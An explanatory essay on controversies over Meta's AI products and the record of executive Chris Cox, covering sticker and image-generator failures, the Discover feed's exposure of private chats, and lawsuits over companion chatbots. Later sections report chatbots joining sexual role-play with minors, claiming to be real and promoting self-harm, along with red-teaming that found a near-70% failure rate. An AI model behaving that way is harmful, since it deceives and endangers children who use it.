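An American case shows why transparency has to come before control. Facebook and Instagram users in Illinois, which has a strict law on facial data, accuse Meta of illegally harvesting their faces to train AI. Meta has asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the plaintiffs can't show it used their particular photos, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*. This is an ordinary legal argument, but only Meta can know which photos it used. By Cox's standard, Meta has done moderately well on control in Europe and poorly in the United States. On transparency, it has disclosed very little beyond the general category of data.

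### Stickers with rifles

In early October 2023, about a week after Meta's AI stickers came out, Pier-Olivier Desbiens, an artist in Montreal, posted some results. Feinberg reported in *Facebook’s new AI sticker tool generates ‘completely unhinged’ images* that the tool had drawn his requests for "Waluigi rifle" and "child soldier", among others. Vice's *Meta’s Deranged AI-Generated Stickers Include Waluigi with a Gun, Child Soldiers* also listed a naked Justin Trudeau and a busty Karl Marx in a dress.

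An image model that has learned what Waluigi, a Nintendo character, and a gun each look like can combine them without having been trained on a picture of both, so no list of forbidden pictures will ever be complete. That excuses some of the odder stickers, but not "child soldier", an obvious phrase to test before release. Dai and colleagues had written that they put "multiple hours" into red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The Decoder's *The Internet is already having "fun" with Meta's generative AI stickers* connected that statement to the failures. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the filters would evolve as the company received more feedback, according to Neowin's *Facebook's AI Sticker tool creates weird ones, like Waluigi with a rifle*.

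Desbiens had asked for a rifle, but a month later some WhatsApp users got a gun or a boy with a gun after typing only "Palestine" or "Muslim boy Palestinian". Bhuiyan (2023) confirmed this with screenshots and tests in *Meta faces allegations of racism against Palestinians over WhatsApp's AI sticker generator*, although results varied from user to user. This failure was worse because the tool added the violence, so a filter that checks the user's words would not catch it. The most likely source is the training data, if pictures labelled with those words often showed armed people, but outsiders can't check that without knowing what the data contained.

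### Couples the generator couldn't draw

In April 2024 Mia Sato of The Verge tried dozens of times to get Meta's image generator on Instagram to show an East Asian man with a white woman, but prompts such as "Asian man and white wife" kept producing two Asian people. According to VentureBeat, the tool got a mixed-race couple right only once, for an Asian woman with a Caucasian husband, and it made the man noticeably older. PetaPixel's *Meta’s AI Image Generator Is Horrible at Generating Mixed-Race Couples* (2024) reported similar results from its own test.

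CNN found that the problem extended beyond Asian men. According to its report, which Madison365 carried, a request for a Black woman with a white husband produced Black couples, and a request for an Asian woman and her Caucasian friend produced two Asian women. The Shade Room noted that the tool refused a plain request for an interracial couple.

Image models often have trouble attaching a description to the right person, and may apply "Asian" to everyone in the image. This mistake would have been more likely if couples in the training photos mostly looked alike. But that can't be the whole explanation, because CNN's request for a Black Jewish man and his Asian wife worked.

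Meta's published tests could easily have missed the problem. A well-lit portrait of the wrong couple would score highly for looks, and if Emu had made the same mistake before and after tuning, the accuracy comparison would have been a tie. Dai and colleagues said they had balanced the dataset and built separate tests for bias, but they didn't publish the results.

When CNN asked for comment, Meta pointed it to an old company blog post. By 10 April the tool could draw an Asian man with a white woman from some prompts but not others, according to NextShark's *Meta’s AI finally imagines an Asian man and a white woman together*. A month later Cox praised the quality of Emu's images at Bloomberg's summit, and the transcript doesn't show anyone asking him about these couples.

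### The Discover feed

At LlamaCon on 29 April 2025, Cox presented the Discover feed as a remedy for users short of ideas. heise online's *Meta AI* explained that it let them swipe through other people's prompts and pictures. Engadget noted at the time that OpenAI's video tool Sora already had a similar feed. But people generally make videos to show to someone, while many of the most useful questions for a chatbot are ones a person would never ask in public, so a feed of real chats was always going to be either unrepresentative or embarrassing.

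Chats were private by default. According to Quartz, a user could publish one by tapping "Share" and then "Post", after which anyone using the app could read it. Meta promised in its announcement of the app that conversations were "not public unless you choose to share them to the feed".

By June the feed contained questions about bowel movements and about whether a relative could be liable for an employer's unpaid taxes. Quartz reported that some posts included phone numbers or email addresses. Others were easy to trace to people's social media accounts, according to *Meta AI searches made public*, a BBC article on Graphic Online. Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'* described one man who had added "keep this private" to posts that were already public. He may have thought the assistant could hide them if he asked.

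Some people seem to have believed that "Share" saved a chat privately, according to Android Authority's *Meta AI's public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025). On most phones, the button opens a list of apps and contacts and sends nothing until the user picks one. The Mozilla Foundation complained in its petition *Meta* (2025), which more than 10,000 people had signed by July, that the app had no familiar signs that a chat was about to become public. Rachel Tobac, a security expert, attributed the mistake more broadly to what people have learned to expect from chatbots, which doesn't include publishing their prompts in a social feed.

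Meta's spokesperson replied that posting took several steps and that the company had intended some friction. That is true, but an extra step does little to protect someone who has misunderstood the previous one. Users had control in that nothing became public without their action, and they could withdraw a post later. But many did not clearly understand what the action did, so the feed failed Cox's test of transparency and their control was much less useful.

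In mid-June Meta added a warning that posted prompts are "public and visible to everyone" and advised users not to share sensitive information. Engadget found that the warning seemed to appear only the first time someone shared a post. Around the same time, the feed began to show mostly images and videos instead of written chats. Users could also make all their earlier posts private at once, but the option was several menus deep in the settings.

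The Discover feed lasted about five months. In September 2025 Meta put Vibes, a stream of short AI-generated videos, at the centre of the app (Meta, *Introducing Vibes*, 2025). *Meta Launches Short-Form AI-Generated Video Feed* (Gánem, 2025) reported that Vibes would replace Discover. Vibes would show videos that people had made for an audience, which are much safer to publish than their questions.

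## What happened when teenagers used the AI characters, and what does the record say about Cox?

The Discover feed mostly embarrassed adults, but teenagers could also use Meta's AI characters. The most serious accusation against any product of Cox's period is that these chatbots held sexual conversations with minors after Meta's own safety staff had objected to the plans.

### The warnings of 2023

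In September 2023, shortly before Meta released its first AI characters, the Wall Street Journal reported on internal company documents about chatbots meant to attract young users. Meta therefore had reason to plan for teenage users from the start.

Two months later, *Parents and therapists worried about teen social media addiction* (Sternlicht, 2023) described the fears of people who work with children. Elizabeth Adams, a child psychiatrist who runs an AI reading coach company, asked her nine-year-old daughter why the character with Kendall Jenner's face was called Billie. The girl guessed that Jenner was hiding her identity because she was famous. This is only one child's answer, but it shows how easily a child could miss Meta's distinction between a celebrity and the character the celebrity "represents".

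Kara Kushnir, a child psychotherapist in New Jersey, worried that children would confide in a chatbot instead of people who could get them help. Some of her autistic patients believed they were forming a real friendship with a chatbot. She granted that this raised their self-esteem, but thought it could still harm them because the relationship wasn't real. A father of three found that Tom Brady's character gave him an outdated World Series score and that a chef character recommended restaurants that didn't exist.

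None of these critics mentioned sex. But according to the same article, Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post had already tested Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, and found that it often talked inappropriately about sex and drugs with users who said they were 13 or 15. Anyone building a chatbot for teenagers in late 2023 could have known about the problem from a competitor's product.

Meta's spokesperson Kevin McAlister answered that the company was adding visible labels to its AI products, a guide for teenagers, and an alert to parents the first time their child chatted with a character. He also said Meta consulted experts on mental health and youth privacy. The alert would tell parents that a conversation had begun but not what it was about, and would give them no way to stop it.

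### What Meta's staff argued about in early 2024

The public learned two years later that people inside Meta had been arguing about this too. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued the company in December 2023 for failing to protect children on Facebook and Instagram. His office obtained internal emails and messages through discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. A filing that quoted them became public on 26 January 2026, according to *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters story carried by DZRH News.

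By January 2024 Meta was building chatbots for companionship, including romance. Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to sell adults a product that created romantic characters under 18. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block such characters because the idea "sexualizes minors".

Sinha and Davis were discussing adults who might want a character that played a child. Staff also disagreed about what actual teenagers should be able to do. Nick Clegg, then in charge of global policy, feared that teenagers might use the companions mainly for sexual interactions. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", he asked in an email, and he predicted a public backlash.

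In February an employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to keep sexually "explicit" conversations away from at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults from using under-age characters for romance. According to a summary of a meeting dated 20 February, he also thought Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed", emphasise choice and "non-censorship", and let adults have "racier" conversations. In March two employees wrote to each other that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls, and that staff were working on romance chatbots available to users under 18. One of them said the safety side had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision".

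Andy Stone, Meta's spokesperson, accused Torrez of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He pointed out that even the chosen documents showed Zuckerberg ordering that explicit chatbots be kept away from younger users and that adults not create under-age characters for romance. Stone was right about that, and the filing contained nothing Zuckerberg had written. A state trying to win a lawsuit will also quote the documents that help it most.

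But in the replies Reuters quoted, Stone didn't deny that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls. A ban on explicit conversations could still allow romantic ones, and a rule for "at least younger teens" may not cover a 16-year-old.

The refusal of parental controls mattered because an off switch doesn't have to detect a bad conversation while it is happening, as most guardrails do. A parent who uses one doesn't have to trust the model, the filters or Meta's definition of "explicit".

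### What reporters found in 2025

In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal published the results of hundreds of test conversations with Meta's chatbots, held over several months. In some, the tester posed as a minor. According to *Meta changes AI chatbots* (Nusca, 2025), the newspaper found that both the Meta AI assistant and characters made by users would join sexual conversations and sometimes escalate them, even when the user was underage or the character was playing a child.

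The assistant also did this in celebrity voices, including those of the actors Judi Dench and Kristen Bell and the wrestler John Cena, although the stars' contracts restricted such use. The voices were part of the spoken version of Meta AI that Cox had promoted on CNBC seven months earlier. They were separate from the celebrity characters of 2023, which Meta had already withdrawn.

The Journal also reported that the chatbots seemed to know that the behaviour was immoral and illegal. This probably reveals less than it appears to, because stories about an adult and a child often mention that the adult is committing a crime, and a language model can produce that fact and then continue the scene. But it does mean that the model had the information it needed to refuse, so the safety training had failed to make a refusal the more likely reply.

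Meta didn't deny what the chatbots had done but called the test "manufactured". It estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of the responses its chatbots gave to users under 18 over thirty days, or one response in 5,000. At that rate, a teenager who received fifty responses a day would get a sexual one about every hundred days on average, though a few teenagers who steered toward sex presumably got most of them. Meta's objection is reasonable about how often this happened, but it is a much weaker defence of the guardrails, because it is very ordinary for a 14-year-old to test a chatbot's limits.

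Meta changed the products anyway, blocking accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play with Meta AI and sharply limiting explicit conversations in the celebrity voices. A teenager who had signed up with an adult's date of birth would still have had an adult account unless Meta detected the false date.

The Journal had also reported that Zuckerberg pushed for looser guardrails, including exempting romantic role-play from the ban on explicit content. A spokesperson denied that the company had neglected protections for young people, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*.

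In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's written standards for what its chatbots could say. Under these standards, it was acceptable for a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Engadget noted that the document also let chatbots argue for racist ideas. Meta told Engadget that the passages were hypothetical examples rather than policy, and that it had removed them. It told Reuters that the document had approved such conversations in error.

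The first of these defences is hard to accept. Examples are the most useful part of a document like this, because people who judge a model's answers need to know where "romantic" ends and "sexual" begins. If they mark a romantic reply to a child as acceptable, training on their judgements can make such replies more likely. The standards also make it harder to treat the Journal's results as just a malfunction, because although Meta's rules didn't permit everything the newspaper found, they permitted conversations that could easily lead to it.

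### How officials responded

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opened an investigation the day after the Reuters report. In September the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered Meta and several other companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots and limited their effects on children. A coalition of state attorneys general, co-led by Kwame Raoul of Illinois, also wrote to the major AI companies, telling them to keep chatbots out of sexually inappropriate conversations with children, according to Raoul's office.

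Later that August, Common Sense Media (2025), a group that rates media for families, advised that nobody under 18 should use Meta AI at all. Its testers found that the chatbots readily promoted self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, and misled teenagers by claiming to be real. The group campaigns for children's safety, and a test designed to find failures can't show how common they are. Still, the chatbots' claims to be real were close to what Adams and Kushnir had worried about in 2023, and Meta had promised labels to prevent that confusion.

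### The trial in New Mexico

Torrez's lawsuit reached a jury in Santa Fe on 2 February 2026. Two weeks later, Damon McCoy, a New York University computer scientist appearing as an expert witness, discussed the results of Meta's own red-teaming, which showed a failure rate of nearly 70% for child sexual exploitation.

The 70% figure is the share of deliberate attempts to draw out forbidden replies in which the chatbot broke Meta's content rules. It doesn't mean that 70% of teenagers' conversations, or even 70% of their sexual ones, went wrong. It is also compatible with Meta's 0.02%, which measures how often sexual content appeared in ordinary use, when most people weren't trying to get around the rules.

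As the headline of Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) indicates, Meta never released the product that failed. The company said it held the product back because of these results. If so, the testing worked as intended. The results are still troubling evidence about the technology, because a company with Meta's resources, and strong reason to be careful on this subject, had built a chatbot that failed most of the tests.

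On 24 March the jury found Meta liable for 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law. It ordered the company to pay $375 million, the maximum of $5,000 per violation, Fortune (2026) reported. The state had accused Meta of misleading people about safety, enabling child sexual exploitation through its design choices and deliberately making its apps addictive. These claims mostly concerned Facebook and Instagram as social networks, and Torrez had sued before the arguments among Meta's staff in early 2024, so the verdict shows little about what the jury thought of the chatbots.

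The second phase dealt with them more directly. After a three-week trial in May without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to the community as a whole. He ordered it to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treating young people, according to Ortutay and Yu (2026). FOX Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* reported that he also required safety measures over five years, including safeguards for AI chatbots. Torrez described the chatbot measure as a direct ban on romantic and sexualised conversations with minors.

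The order protects only children in New Mexico, and PBS reported that Meta had no deadline for carrying it out. Meta said it disagreed with the ruling and would appeal.

### Which protections teenagers have now

Meta had begun to change its policy before the trial. In October 2025 it announced parental controls that would let parents turn off their children's private chats with AI characters, which was broadly what the safety staff had asked for in early 2024. In January 2026, days before the New Mexico filing became public, Meta suspended teenagers' access to the characters everywhere. A spokesperson told Engadget that the pause would last "until the updated version is ready".

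The pause covered characters but not the Meta AI assistant, even though the Journal had found sexual conversations in both. This makes some sense, because a character encourages attachment and role-play in a way that a homework helper doesn't, so removing characters probably removes much of the risk. But users can ask the assistant to play a part too. Teenagers' safety on the assistant still depends on filters, training and the parental supervision that Meta extended to its separate AI app in October 2026.

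On 26 August 2026 Meta settled a much larger case with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia. It agreed to pay about $12 billion over ten years, and roughly $5 billion more if its competitors accept similar terms. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) noted in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the company admitted no wrongdoing. The agreement gives teenagers on Facebook and Instagram a default limit of two hours a day, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and hidden like counts.

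AI characters don't appear in Meta's published list of protections. Torrez, whose state had gone to trial on its own, had won a court ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors. He told Gioino (2026), in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, that he had hoped for a similar ban nationwide. He still called the deal historic.

The settlement could help indirectly. It requires Meta to be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart within a year, and to meet set standards of accuracy. Any rule about teenagers and chatbots depends on that ability, as the April 2025 changes did. The daily limit may be less useful because Meta excluded direct messaging from it, so that teenagers could stay in touch with friends and family. People also talk to AI characters in chats, so if the characters return, a teenager might be able to talk to one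 for hours after the limit has closed the rest of Instagram.

Some of the attorneys general already think they still need to deal with chatbots. Colorado's Phil Weiser said on the day of the settlement that chatbots "pose a comparable concern" to social media, according to Whitford and Miller (2026), in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*. Torrez was drafting a state law to extend child safety protections to chatbots.

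### Cox's part in these decisions

The Reuters account of the January 2026 filing doesn't mention Cox, so it doesn't link him to any of the messages or to the February 2024 meeting. The closest it comes is the phrase "GenAI leadership", in the message about parental controls.

Ahmad Al-Dahle led Meta's generative AI group at the time and reported to Cox. The employee could have meant Al-Dahle, his deputies, Cox or several of them. The employee described these leaders as resisting parental controls by citing a decision that Zuckerberg had already made. They may have agreed with Zuckerberg, argued against him earlier and lost, or just passed the decision on. The message is one colleague's summary to another, so it is weak evidence even of what the leaders said.

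The evidence about Zuckerberg is also second-hand, but there is more of it, and Meta's spokesperson relied on part of it. It is reasonable to conclude that he set the general direction, which was to restrict explicit content for younger users but otherwise allow more than the safety staff wanted.

Cox was responsible for the group as any senior executive is responsible for the teams below him. Judging from the organisation chart, he probably also knew about a dispute that had reached both Zuckerberg and Clegg. Neither point shows which side he took.

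Cox's public remarks don't fill this gap in the record. Seven weeks before the Journal published its tests, he told investors about his ten-year-old son's chat with the assistant about Dungeons & Dragons. The boy used it in the car with his father beside him, which is close to the safest way a child could use it. The story doesn't show what Cox thought a 15-year-old should be able to do with a romantic character while alone at night.

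We can learn little about Cox from the later corrections either. Alexandr Wang's lab had taken over the AI teams by the time Meta announced parental controls in October 2025, so Cox may have had no part in that decision or in the pause that followed.

Clegg's objection became public only because New Mexico obtained his email and chose to file it. Cox may have written something similar, the opposite, or nothing, and there is no fair way to guess his private view from his absence.
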